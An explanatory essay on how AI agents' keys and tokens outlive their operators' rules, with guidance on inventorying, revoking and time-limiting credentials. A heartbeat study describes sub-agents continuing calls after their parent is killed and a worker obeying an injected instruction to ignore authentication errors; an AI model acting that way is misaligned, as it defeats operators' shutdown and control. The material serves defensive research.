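# Why an AI agent's credentials can outlast its operator's rules

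## What an agent holds and where its operator's rules are kept

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out on other systems through tools. It might query a database, send a message or place an order. These systems run separately from the agent and often belong to someone else, so the agent needs a credential, which is a key, token, certificate or password that a system accepts as proof that the sender may make the request. The agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it. The operator's policy is its set of rules about where the agent may run, what it may do and until when.

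An operator's policy and an agent's credentials are usually kept in different places. The policy may be a paragraph in an approval form, a few lines in a configuration file, or an instruction in the text that the model reads before it starts work. The agent, or the software around it, holds the credentials. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, has the operator both set the policies and provision the credentials. But having one party do both does not link the credentials to the policies, so a credential can keep working after the rule that justified it has changed.

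A hypothetical company runs a purchasing agent to reorder supplies. The agent is unattended, meaning it runs on a schedule or trigger with nobody watching each action, and it makes 10 calls a second to other systems, or 36,000 an hour. Its key to a supplier's ordering service has no expiry date. Its access token for the company's document system lasts one hour, but the agent's software renews it automatically. It also holds a session in the company's cloud account, where the stock records are. The company has set three rules: the agent is for use in the EU only, it must not sign contracts, and its work ends on 31 March. Someone who inspected only the three credentials would have trouble guessing that any of these rules existed.

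### One request, step by step

The document system uses OAuth 2.0, a standard by which online services let a program act for someone. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines four roles. The resource owner is whoever can grant access to the data. The client is the program that wants the data, here the agent. The authorization server, or issuer, creates the tokens. The resource server holds the data and accepts or rejects each request. Before OAuth, people gave programs their own password, and they could shut out one program only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too.

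For the purchasing agent, a request to read a supplier's file goes like this:

1. The company writes its rules down: EU only, no signing, an end date of 31 March.
2. The agent's software asks for access and names the permissions it wants, which OAuth calls scopes. Someone with authority over the documents, perhaps the head of procurement, approves the request on a page that the issuer runs.
3. The issuer creates an access token that stands for those scopes and for a period of time, and sends it to the agent's software.
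4. The agent sends its request to the document system with the token attached.
5. The document system checks the token and, if the token is valid, serves the request.

The rules are present at step 1, and they may be present at step 2 if the head of procurement has them in mind while reading the approval page. They affect step 3 only as far as somebody has turned them into a scope or lifetime for the credential. Only the credential counts at steps 4 and 5, which repeat even though the first three steps may never happen again.

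The check of the agent's credential at step 5 can be strict. *Authorization* (2026), the access specification for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, requires the agent's software to attach a token to every web request. The server must validate the token, confirm that it was issued for that server, and reject it if it has expired.

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes how a desktop assistant uses the same standard to fetch a board presentation from a company file store. The assistant's first request carries no token, so the server refuses it and points to the issuer. After the user approves, the assistant tries again with a token. On this account, the issuer determines who the client is and what access it has, while the resource server determines whether the token is valid there and whether policy allows the call. That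 policy is the resource server's own. The supplier's ordering service can enforce the supplier's rules, such as credit limits, but it has never received the purchasing company's end date. An operator's rule can stop a request only if it reaches an enforcement point, a place in some system where software can block it.

Consent has the same weakness. The user consents once, at step 2, and Dissanayaka points out that the agent may act hundreds of calls later in ways the user never specifically pictured. The purchasing agent makes its first thousand calls in under two minutes.

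### The credentials and how an agent gets them

An API key is a long secret string that a service ties to an account. (An API, or application programming interface, is the part of a service that other programs call.) Somebody generates the key on a settings page and pastes it into a file or an environment variable, where the agent's software reads it. Nobody has to see an approval page for this particular agent. Under the Model Context Protocol, the authorisation procedure is optional, and tool servers that run on the agent's own machine should take their credentials from the environment instead. Surapani and colleagues class static keys as coarse because one key covers a whole endpoint or account. They describe revocation of these keys, which means declaring them invalid before they would have expired, as manual and irregular.

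An API key works for whoever presents it, and so does the usual kind of access token, called a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion to Hardt's document, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use equally, without having to prove possession of a separate cryptographic key. Its sample reply from an issuer contains an access token that lasts 3,600 seconds and a refresh token. The purchasing agent holds both kinds of token for the document system.

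The refresh token makes the access token "renew itself". After an hour the access token expires, and the document system answers the agent's next request with an error. The agent's software then sends the refresh token to the issuer, which returns a new access token with the same scopes or narrower ones, and work resumes. Hardt specifies that refresh tokens never go to resource servers, so the document system does not see the credential that keeps the access alive. The issuer has contact with the agent only about once an hour, and the agent makes 36,000 calls elsewhere in between. The issuer could check the rules at each renewal, but it can refuse only on grounds that somebody has given it.

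This arrangement is reasonable for long jobs. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts standards for agents, notes that OAuth deployments often assumed short interactions, whereas an agent's task may run for a long time, so the 2026 revision of the protocol documents how programs can request refresh tokens. Because an agent can use a refresh token to replace each expired access token, the one-hour limit on each token does not limit how long the agent keeps its access.

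A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. An administrator creates it, grants it permissions, and either attaches a key to it or lets the machine that hosts the program log in as that account. OAuth has a counterpart in which the client presents its own credentials to the issuer and gets a token without anyone approving the request at that moment. Companies used service accounts long before they used agents. According to Surapani and colleagues, a conventional service account runs a stable program against resources chosen in advance, while an agent picks its tools as it runs. Permissions that were harmless when a nightly backup script held them can therefore lead to many more actions when a model chooses how to use them.

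A cloud session is a set of temporary credentials from a cloud provider. The program proves to the provider which machine or service account it is running as, and receives credentials that last for a limited time. The platform's software commonly fetches replacements for as long as the job runs. The proof, called workload identity, reliably identifies the running program, but it doesn't establish whom the program is acting for or what task it is doing. The provider can confirm that a request for stock records comes from the purchasing agent's machine, but not whether the company still wants that machine to buy anything.

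### Access-control lists and capabilities

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes two basic ways to control access, using the example of a guard at a door. The guard can hold a list of the people who may enter, like a store clerk who checks a customer's name against a list of those with credit. Or the visitor can carry something that opens the door, like a key, and the guard needs no list. An access-control list works the first way and a capability the second.

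*Capability Myths Demolished*, a 2003 report by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, starts from a familiar picture of list systems and capability systems. A table has a row for each user and a column for each resource, and each cell records what that user may do with that resource. A list system stores each column with its resource, and a capability system stores each row with its user, but the information is the same. The systems differ in how anyone changes a cell, which the table leaves out. In practice, the power to edit a list goes with the resource, while each holder of capabilities manages its own.

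An owner can easily take back access granted through a list by striking out the name, and the next attempt fails. Taking back a capability has long been hard. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a user, Doe, who lets another user, Smith, read a file and then realises that it contains confidential information. Smith has stored a copy of the capability somewhere, and Doe has no way to disable it. Doe can destroy the file, but that also hurts everyone else who was using it properly. Smith may also have passed copies on, and Doe would have to search the entire system to find out who has one.

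The standard way to make access revocable in a capability system is indirection. In an example from Miller and colleagues, Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol. She gives him a capability to a forwarder that relays his messages to Carol, and she keeps the ability to turn the forwarder off. Once she does, his capability no longer reaches Carol. Miller and colleagues are therefore right to call it a myth that access can't be revoked in a capability system, but, as they acknowledge, Bob still holds the capability itself. Alice also has to set up the forwarder in advance. If she gives Bob a direct capability to Carol in January, she can't insert a forwarder into it in March.

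Systems don't use lists for everything, mostly because searching a list on every access is slower than comparing a ticket with an expected value. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that most real systems combine the two, so that a guard with a list hands out temporary tickets and guards lower down accept them. The designers then have to keep the list and the tickets consistent. OAuth works this way, with the issuer's records as the list and the access token as the ticket. An API key combines the two differently. The agent carries it like a capability, but the service normally looks it up in a table, so deleting one row is enough to revoke it. However, nobody at the supplier has any reason to delete the row for the purchasing agent's key on 31 March.

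### A token as a stored decision

Hardt defines an access token as "a string representing an authorization issued to the client". The string may be an identifier used to look up the authorisation in a record, or it may contain the authorisation itself and a signature. Either way, the token gives the resource server a stored copy of the issuer's past decision, which can conflict with the current rule. The signature proves that the issuer made the decision and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the issuer would decide the same way today.

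The two kinds of token differ in how easily anyone can correct a disagreement. If the token is only an identifier, the issuer can change the record and the next lookup will pick up the change, though Jones and Hardt note that the lookup may need an extra exchange between the server and the issuer. If the token contains the decision, the server can verify it alone, and the decision applies until the token expires, unless the server has another way to learn of a change. But the lookup reads the issuer's record, not the operator's rule, so if the company brings its end date forward in its own configuration file and doesn't update the issuer's records, both kinds of token keep working.

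Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access. They were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, and held that if authority changes, the system must update the remembered results. Their own hardware design shows how much work that can be. After first checking a list, the processor keeps a copy of the permission in a fast "shadow" register. A later change to the list does not affect copies that running processors have already loaded, so restoring full revocability means clearing every such register in every processor. Similarly, a resource server that validates a token on all 36,000 calls in an hour checks every access, but it does so against a remembered result.

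Expiry dates limit how stale a decision can get, but they can still let an agent keep working after its operator's end date. Suppose the agent renews its access token at 23:59 on 31 March and the document system checks only the token. The token lasts until 00:59, long enough for up to 35,400 calls after the end date, and then the software renews it again unless somebody has told the issuer to stop. Expiry helps even less with the other two rules, because a token that is one second old can be just as wrong about contracts as one that is 59 minutes old.

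Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, put the requirement in a formula. Let P be the approved policy, M(P) the credentials and checks that implement it, and E(M(P)) the effects that those controls let through. Let α translate those effects into the policy's own vocabulary, and let ⟦P⟧ be everything the policy permits. Then the system preserves the policy if

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

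The condition is that the controls allow only what the policy allows. In their example, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The issuer reduces this to a general permission to send mail, so a message to Bob goes through even though the mail server validates the credential correctly. If the operator later replaces the policy P with a stricter P′ but leaves the old credentials and checks in place, a system that met the condition before may now fail it, even though no component behaves differently.

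### Four failures

Sometimes the rule was never enforceable. The company forbids the purchasing agent to sign contracts, but the document system has a single scope for writing, which includes signing, so the token permits signatures from the moment it is issued. Surapani and colleagues make the same complaint about a typical permission to send email, which does not encode the task, the recipient or the limits on content. Some credentials can carry their own limits, but these help only if the receiving server can interpret them.

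An enforceable rule may also be checked only at the start. For example, a script might confirm that the agent's machine is in Frankfurt, launch the agent, and never run again, even if the cloud platform moves the job to Virginia two weeks later. Spending limits can fail in a similar way. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates to two others, giving each an allowance of one. Each allowance is within the limit when the agent grants it, but together the two can buy two items. Checking each allowance as it is granted doesn't catch this, so someone has to track the total as the purchases happen.

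In a third kind of case, the rule changes but the systems that enforce it don't receive the change. Suppose the company falls out with its supplier, brings the end date forward from 31 March to 15 March, and edits the policy file. The issuer keeps renewing the access token because its records still have the old date or no date, and the supplier's service keeps accepting the key. These systems may well check every request, but against the wrong version of the rule.

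Finally, work may continue after the company revokes the credential. If the agent submitted an order a second earlier, the supplier already has it, and as Zhou and Zhang point out, revoking the agent's credential does not cancel it. If the request timed out, the company does not know whether the order exists, and it cannot find out by revoking the credential, which only blocks another attempt. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed a similar problem, without offering a general answer, in which an owner withdraws access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the file is sensitive, but cutting the user off at once may be severely disruptive.

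These failures can be hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose the supplier's log shows that it processed an order from the agent on 2 April. Perhaps nobody gave the supplier an end date to enforce, or a start-up script checked the date only once, in January, or the end date used to be 30 June and the company told no one outside that it had changed. In all three cases, revoking the key would at least stop the next order. But the company may have revoked the key on time, when the order was already in the supplier's queue. In that case, someone has to call the supplier.

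## Finding the agents and credentials that are still live

Suppose that on 1 April somebody remembers the end date and deletes the purchasing agent from the dashboard of the platform that runs it. This stops the agent's schedule, but the dashboard controls only the program. The supplier, the issuer and the cloud provider each decide which credentials to accept, so the key, the refresh token and the service account still work. Anyone with a copy of the key, perhaps from a backup of the configuration file, can still order supplies in the company's name.

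*Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, a Help Net Security article by a writer at the compliance-software company Sprinto, notes that when an employee leaves, the company's login system shows the applications connected to that person's account, and one switch turns off most of the access. An agent rarely comes with a list of its connected applications, so someone has to make one.

### Building the inventory

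The purchasing agent's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of procurement, with a named deputy | Approval form, or whoever pays for the agent |
| Purpose | Reorder supplies in the EU until 31 March | Approval form |
| Credentials | Supplier key; document access and refresh tokens; cloud service account | Configuration files, issuer's records, cloud account |
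| Reach | Place orders; read, write and sign documents; read stock records | Permission settings at each service |
| Triggers | A schedule, and a web address that the warehouse system calls when stock is low | Scheduler and platform settings |
| Last run | 31 March, 23:59 | Platform's run log and each service's own log |

Reach means what the credentials permit, regardless of the agent's instructions, so the entry should include signing even though the company has forbidden it. The credentials field should hold a label for each key and its storage location, but never the key itself, so that someone who steals the inventory doesn't get the keys with it.

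The search has to start from both the agents and the credentials. Listing what each agent holds will miss every credential whose agent has already gone, and Sprinto warns that an agent can drop out of the inventory months before its credentials leave the permissions list. So somebody also has to go through the supplier's active keys, the issuer's approved programs and the cloud account's service accounts, and find the agent that each belongs to. Any credential that can't be matched to an agent is a candidate for revocation.

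How hard it is to find live agents and their credentials depends on where the agents run. *The Agentic Pulse*, a report by Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, covers three kinds. Production agents, which engineers deploy as back-end services, need their own service accounts, which an administrator can list. Local agents, such as a coding assistant on an employee's laptop, use the employee's login, so the systems they reach log their actions as the employee's. They made up 68.6% of the agents that Token Security found at its customers, and each had on average more than ten configuration files scattered around the machine. Agentic chatbots are chat assistants that somebody, often in sales or marketing, has connected to company systems. Their access is easy to overlook. Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, said in Help Net Security's *AI agent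 intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* that the user may see only a helpful assistant, with the credentials hidden in its tool settings.

Software can do part of the search. Microsoft is adding a registry to Agent 365, its product for managing agents. Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* (2026) reports that the registry supports more than 20 types of local agent. Someone still has to look for agents of other types and for the keys of agents that no longer exist.

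Managers tend to overestimate how much they can see of their agents. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals. 68% reported high confidence in their view of their agents, yet 82% had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, so at least half reported both. Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The press release's headline overstates the result. It says that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents now, but the respondents were describing agents they had since found. Finding one may even be a sign that an organisation is looking. Rubrik Zero Labs' *The State of the Agent* (2026) asked 1,625 IT and security leaders about visibility more directly, and only 23% reported full visibility of their agents. According to ITWeb's *As agentic AI adoption accelerates, Rubrik warns of growing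 security gaps*, the report itself says that figure is probably an overestimate. Rubrik sells security and recovery software.

The owner can be the hardest field to fill in. Delinea (2026), which sells access-control software, found in a survey of 1,000 senior finance leaders in the US and UK that only 22% had a single named owner for each application in one system of record. The question was about applications, not agents, but some respondents also reported agents that had kept operating after the person who deployed them left. This is why the purchasing agent's entry names a deputy. The Sprinto article recommends giving every agent an owner and a review date on the day it goes live, which is much easier than working out two years later who built it.

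### How much idle access there is

Nearly all the figures on idle agents come from companies that sell products to deal with them. Two of these companies counted agents in their customers' systems, which is better evidence than asking managers, but a security firm's customers aren't a random sample. They may have bought the product because they had unusually many idle agents, or because they were unusually careful.

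Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports that 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days and 44% had not run in 180. Arrakis measured idleness from each agent's last recorded run, so it could count idle time from before the study began.

Some of those agents are supposed to be idle. An agent that prepares a quarterly report runs about every 91 days, so roughly a third of the time it will have been idle for at least 60 days. Even if every agent that had run in the past 180 days were quarterly, with starting dates spread evenly, they would account for only about 19 of the 32 percentage points between the two figures. They could account for more if many of them run on the same day, such as the first of the quarter, and Arrakis happened to count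 late in the quarter. The 44% is the safer guide to abandonment, though an annual agent would also fall into that group about half the time. An operator can't classify an agent by its last run without knowing its schedule, so the inventory needs to record both.

An idle agent may also be easy for an outsider to start. About a quarter of the dormant agents in the Arrakis study had an unsigned webhook that someone outside the organisation could use. An unsigned webhook is a web address that starts the agent without checking who sent the request. An outsider who starts an agent this way doesn't need to steal its key, because the agent will use the key for them. If "dormant" refers to the 60-day group, nearly one enabled agent in five was both idle and had a webhook open to outsiders. Across all the agents, 22.9% had at least one unsecured trigger, and 19% used keys or tokens that never expired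 and were stored in the agent's own configuration.

Token Security reports that 65.4% of agentic chatbots had never been used since they were created, though their access remained active. The figure covers only agentic chatbots, and the report gives no sample size. A chatbot built last week would count the same as one abandoned a year ago, so the figure would be more informative if the report also gave the chatbots' ages. The report also found that 28.8% of the agentic chatbots were open to the whole organisation, and anyone who can use a chatbot can in effect use its access. Of the chatbots' external actions, 51% relied on hard-coded credentials rather than OAuth, so an issuer may have no approval record for them.

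Surveys show what organisations have in place for removing access. Delinea (2026) published one in September covering 2,254 IT and security leaders in eight countries, all at organisations that use AI and have at least 500 employees. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, 42% said that their organisation had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Some of these organisations revoke access on a schedule or at the next audit, and others rely on employees to disconnect their tools, so the 42% figure isn't the share with stray credentials. The other 58% could have stray credentials too, since an automatic process may cover the company's official tools and miss the ones that staff connected themselves.

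Access may linger partly because many firms see no workable alternative. In an earlier Delinea (2026) survey of more than 2,000 IT decision-makers, 59% said they had none to standing privileged access for agents and other non-human accounts, meaning powerful access that stays on whether or not anyone is using it. Only 21% of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents. I would not put much weight on any one of these percentages, but counts of agents and surveys of managers show the same weakness.

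### Old credentials in attackers' hands

A credential in an idle agent's settings may have stopped working long ago, and the only way to find out is to test it. In January 2026 GitGuardian, which sells software that scans for leaked secrets, ran such a test on a large scale, retrying secrets that had leaked in public code and that it had confirmed as valid in 2022. More than 64% still worked, according to GitGuardian's article in Help Net Security, *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke*. If the secrets stopped working at a steady rate, only about one in eight did so each year. The figure covers credentials of every kind, not just agents' credentials, and leaves out any that had already stopped working in 2022. But these secrets had been public for over three years, and one would expect a company to revoke exposed secrets first.

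Some owners may think they have dealt with the leak. A developer who notices a key in published code will often delete the line, but the key stays in the project's history and the service still accepts it. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos en cinco* (2026) reports that GitHub advises replacing an exposed credential immediately. Cleaning the history is optional by comparison.

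In November 2026 Microsoft reported a case in which an attacking agent searched public code, found an application's leaked credential that still worked and, five minutes after starting the search, was taking data from the company's Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft service for storing secrets. Infobae stresses that this was one observed case, not an average. Many accounts link it to ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing security with AI agents. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that attackers took up the tool within weeks of its release in July. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* points out that Microsoft attributed the five-minute case to agentic software in general. The five minutes are counted from the start of the attacker's search, not from the leak, so the credential may have been exposed for years beforehand. A company that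 reviews its credentials every week is too slow to stop a five-minute attack, but it can revoke a key before anybody looks for it.

Barracuda, a security company, also had an intrusion. It was slower, though Kjoelen (2026), in *Forty-four hours*, describes it as moving at machine speed. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that the attackers started with an unused cloud key and compromised about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected them. Because the key was unused, Barracuda could have revoked it without losing anything.

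Usually the decision is harder, because the credential is in use. Customers connect Drift, Salesloft's marketing chat agent, to services such as Salesforce and Google Workspace. *AI Security* (Kolhe, 2026) describes how attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, moved into Drift's cloud environment, and stole the OAuth tokens that Drift held for its customers' connections. In August they used the tokens to take business contacts, Salesforce data and internal API keys. The breach exposed more than 700 organisations. Many of the tokens were months old, and the services treated requests made with them as Drift's normal traffic.

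Kolhe, who works for the identity company Okta, blames the tokens' long life, but I think that is only part of the explanation. Customers who were still using Drift needed it to have working access, and if a thief can copy a supplier's whole store of tokens, including refresh tokens, shortening the life of each access token does little by itself. An inventory would have helped customers in more modest ways. Customers who had stopped using Drift could have disconnected it before August, and the rest would have known which of their data the stolen token could reach.

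The web-hosting company Vercel disclosed a breach in April 2026. *The Revocation Horizon*, an essay from the publisher Verik, traces it to February, when someone at the AI company Context.ai downloaded a video game cheat that carried password-stealing software. The attackers got tokens that Context.ai held for its users, including one for a Vercel employee who had clicked "Allow All" when signing up. They used that token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace as the employee, and from there they reached internal settings and some customers' credentials. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* gives the same outline more briefly.

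The Verik essay calls the two months between the theft and the disclosure the "observable revocation gap". This measures revocation only loosely, because the token may have stopped working before Vercel disclosed the theft, and the delay had more to do with noticing the theft than with how quickly Vercel could revoke a token. The sign-up is more useful for someone building an inventory, because an inventory based on purchase orders or the engineering team's list of agents would probably have missed it. An administrator can normally find such a grant in the list of outside programs that staff have approved through their work accounts.

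### Retiring an agent and checking that its access is gone

Before an operator switches an agent off, someone has to find out who depends on it. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the technology-services company Concentrix recommends auditing the agent's last 60 days of activity. That is too short for an agent that runs once a quarter, because about a third of the time those 60 days contain no run. The audit should cover at least one full cycle of the agent's least frequent task. It should also identify any work the agent has queued or handed on, because revoking the agent's credentials may not stop that work.

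Shared tokens cause the most trouble at this stage. Okta's *Threat Research* defines a secret as shared when more than one user knows it or when it is stored in more than one place. Suppose a script that matches invoices and a screen in the warehouse also use the purchasing agent's supplier key. The supplier's log records the key but not which program sent it, so nobody can tell which calls or permissions belong to the agent. Revoking the key may also stop the invoice matching, but if the company keeps the key active for that reason, the agent keeps its access for as long as the script is in use.

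Before revoking the shared key, the company can give the script and the screen a new key each, with only the permissions they need, and then watch the old key's log. Any further calls come from a program that nobody listed. Once a full cycle has passed without any, the company can revoke the old key with little risk of an outage. If the key has leaked, though, the company has to revoke it at once and repair whatever breaks. Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket advises IT Brew's readers to give every agent its own key from the start, which avoids the problem.

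A credential has to be revoked at the service that accepts it. For the purchasing agent, that means the supplier's settings page, the issuer's list of approved programs and the cloud account. Some access has no key to delete. Will Pocknell of the technology firm Insight gives the example of an agent that logs in through Microsoft's identity system and has permissions in Google's cloud, because the Google side is configured to trust Microsoft's tokens. That configuration also has to be removed.

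Someone should then test that the revocation worked. Before the revocation, a tester uses the agent's key to send the supplier a harmless request, such as one for the price list, and confirms that it succeeds. Afterwards the tester sends the same request again and should get a refusal that gives the credential as the reason. A timeout or a wrong address would also make the request fail, even if the key still worked. The refresh token needs its own test at the issuer, since the document system may reject an expired access token while the issuer would still replace it. The company should therefore keep its copy of each credential until the tests are over. A team that wipes the configuration file first can no longer test the key and has to rely on the supplier's assurance that it was revoked.

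An intruder who has been using old credentials may have created new ones, so testing the old ones is not enough. After attackers compromised the cloud backup service of ConnectWise, a software supplier, the company disabled its own connections to customers. But Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* explains that ConnectWise could not establish what had changed in every customer's Microsoft 365 account, where an attacker might have added a credential or increased a permission. Microsoft counted more than 2,250 customer organisations where the attackers had tried to sign in, which is not a count of successful breaches. Each customer had to examine its own account, and one with an up-to-date inventory could compare what it found with what the inventory listed.

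A company should keep an agent's retirement record after the agent is gone. The Sprinto writer imagines a loan applicant whose lawyer asks, two years later, why an agent turned her down, when the company has overwritten the prompt and let the logs expire. Pocknell describes a cleanup so thorough that the agent might almost never have existed. A company can do both by destroying the credentials and keeping the evidence, except for any customer data it has no reason or right to retain.

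The Sprinto writer would also record when the company disabled the agent's identity and when anything last acted under it. If the last action came after the identity was disabled, something is still running or still has access. This check works well for a busy agent like the purchasing agent, whose next call would come within a tenth of a second. It works badly for an agent that has been idle for 180 days, because its last action will predate the shutdown whether or not its key still works. The company most needs to test the keys of these idle agents.

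## Choosing how long a credential lasts and what limits it carries

Revoking a key by hand works only if somebody remembers to do it. If the company sets up its purchasing agent again next year, it could choose credentials that stop working unless they are renewed, or that work only for certain requests. The options include an expiry time, a heartbeat, a fixed number of uses, a new credential for each task, a private key that the sender must hold, and conditions written into the credential. The company can combine these, but most also make it easier to stop the agent by accident.

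### Calls left after withdrawal

Suppose the company withdraws the agent's access by telling the issuer to stop renewing its token, but the document system doesn't hear of this and accepts the current token until it expires. The time between revoking a credential and the last request accepted with it is the revocation lag, and here it can be as long as the token has left to run. So

calls after withdrawal ≤ speed × remaining lifetime.

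The purchasing agent makes 10 calls a second. If its token lasts an hour and the company withdraws access five minutes after issuing it, the agent can still make 33,000 calls in the remaining 55 minutes. With a five-minute token, it could make at most 3,000 calls after access is withdrawn. A token limited to 50 uses allows at most 50 calls, however fast the agent makes them.

Tighter limits mean more frequent renewals and less time to ride out a fault:

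| Credential | Most calls after withdrawal | Renewals or heartbeats an hour | Longest the agent can run if these stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expiry | No limit | 0 | No limit |
| One hour, withdrawn after five minutes | 33,000 | 1 | 60 minutes |
| Five minutes, withdrawn at once | 3,000 | 12 | 5 minutes |
| Heartbeat every 10 seconds, valid for up to 40 | 400 | 360 | 40 seconds |
| 50 uses | 50 | 720 | 5 seconds |

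A six-second outage at the issuer is enough to stop an agent with a 50-use token, but it would probably not interrupt one with a one-hour token.

### Fixed lifetimes and automatic renewal

A key with no expiry date is the easiest to run because it never needs renewing and an outage at the issuer can't stop it. It is also easy to steal. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, observes that many agent frameworks guide developers to keep such keys in unencrypted environment variables. The cloud company Fly.io deliberately strips the expiry from tokens that running services use because, as *Operationalizing Macaroons* explains, one doesn't usually want those tokens to expire. Fly.io can instead lock them to a particular machine, which makes a stolen copy useless elsewhere but wouldn't end the purchasing agent's access on 31 March.

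*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers tokens that last about five minutes before the agent must refresh them. If somebody has revoked the agent's access, the refresh fails. The receiving service doesn't have to delay every transaction to check elsewhere whether the token is still valid, but the agent has to wait at each refresh.

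A short lifetime limits the damage only if the issuer eventually stops renewing the credential. If nobody has given the issuer the end date, it keeps replacing the purchasing agent's tokens after 31 March. If the company discovers this at midnight a week later, the agent could already have made 6,048,000 calls, whether each token lasted an hour or five minutes. The shorter lifetime only reduces how many more calls the last token allows, from up to 36,000 to up to 3,000.

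The issuer can set each token to expire after five minutes or at the end of 31 March, whichever comes first. To catch later changes to that date, the issuer has to check the company's current rule at every renewal and refuse to renew if the rule no longer allows the work. The company can also cap renewals, which is a cruder safeguard. With five-minute tokens and a limit of 12 renewals, the agent can run for 65 minutes before somebody has to approve it again, so it can make at most 39,000 calls after an end date that the issuer never received.

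*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, found almost no research on expiring a token when its authority lapses. The work it reviewed usually treats credentials as configuration to set once, rather than as state that somebody has to govern.

### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a signal that one program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, uses heartbeats to cut off sub-agents, the helper agents that a parent agent starts, once the operator shuts the parent down. It works like this:

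1. Every 10 seconds the parent signs a short message that contains the number of the current time slot, and sends it to its sub-agents.
2. When a sub-agent wants to use a service, it signs a random challenge from the service with its own key and attaches the parent's latest heartbeat.
3. The service checks both signatures and uses its own clock to check that the heartbeat is no more than three slots old. It needs only a stored copy of the parent's public key, so it can do this without contacting an issuer.

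If the operator stops the parent, no new heartbeats appear and the old ones soon go stale. The sub-agents can keep authenticating for at most the permitted age of a heartbeat, plus one interval, plus any clock error. With a permitted age of 30 seconds and an interval of 10, the limit is 40 seconds plus the clock error, and Deochake measured 39.2 seconds.

In a test with real agents, five workers running on GPT-4o-mini kept working after their parent was killed. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 more calls in 44.7 seconds. With heartbeats on shorter settings, they made 48 in 11.9 seconds and then none. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the heartbeats reduced the total by shortening the time the workers could keep going. At that rate, the ordinary tokens would have allowed about 14,000 calls over the full hour. Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement, which compares 40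 seconds with a full hour. Compared with a fresh five-minute token, it would be 7.5-fold.

The method also worked when a worker received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and continue. The worker obeyed and tried 10 more calls, but the service refused them all. An instruction in the agent's prompt to stop when the parent stops would have been much easier to override.

Healthy agents also freeze if heartbeats fail to reach them for about 40 seconds. Occasional losses matter less. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats went missing, services wrongly refused only 0.15% of attempts. The parent can sign heartbeats in advance to cover a planned disconnection, but sub-agents can keep using those after the parent stops. The clocks also have to agree. When a service's clock ran 30 seconds slow, the 40-second window grew to 70 seconds. Anyone who steals the parent's signing key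 can produce heartbeats until the operator gets a new key to every service.

Keeping the signing key in a hardware device makes theft harder but adds a device that can fail. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) describes a computing job with 16 processes that all depended on heartbeats signed by one device. When the experimenters detached the device, the supervising software killed all 16 processes, the first after 293 milliseconds (1.2 seconds in an earlier run). This is very fast for an emergency stop, but a device failure would have ended the job just as quickly.

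A heartbeat shows only that the parent is running, whether or not the operator still wants it to. If the company leaves the parent on after 31 March, the parent keeps signing, with the same result as a refresh token that nobody has cancelled. Somebody has to connect the heartbeat to the rule, for example by having the parent check the current end date before it signs.

Heartbeats and short lifetimes also stop only requests that somebody checks. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may already have used its token to create another token or start a job that no longer needs the original. Either can continue after the original token expires.

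### Parakhin's comparison with cache coherence

A limit on how many times a credential can be used holds no matter how fast the agent works. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, calls time-based expiry "ill-suited for high-velocity agents" and proposes limiting the number of operations instead. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) develops the idea in detail, starting from a problem in processor design.

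Each core in a multicore processor keeps copies of memory in a small, fast store called a cache. When one core changes a value, the other cores' copies are out of date, and the hardware follows a coherence protocol to update or discard them. Parakhin compares the issuer's record to the memory, each token to a cached copy of a permission, and a revocation to a change that has not yet reached every copy. Saltzer and Schroeder's shadow registers had much the same problem with outdated copies.

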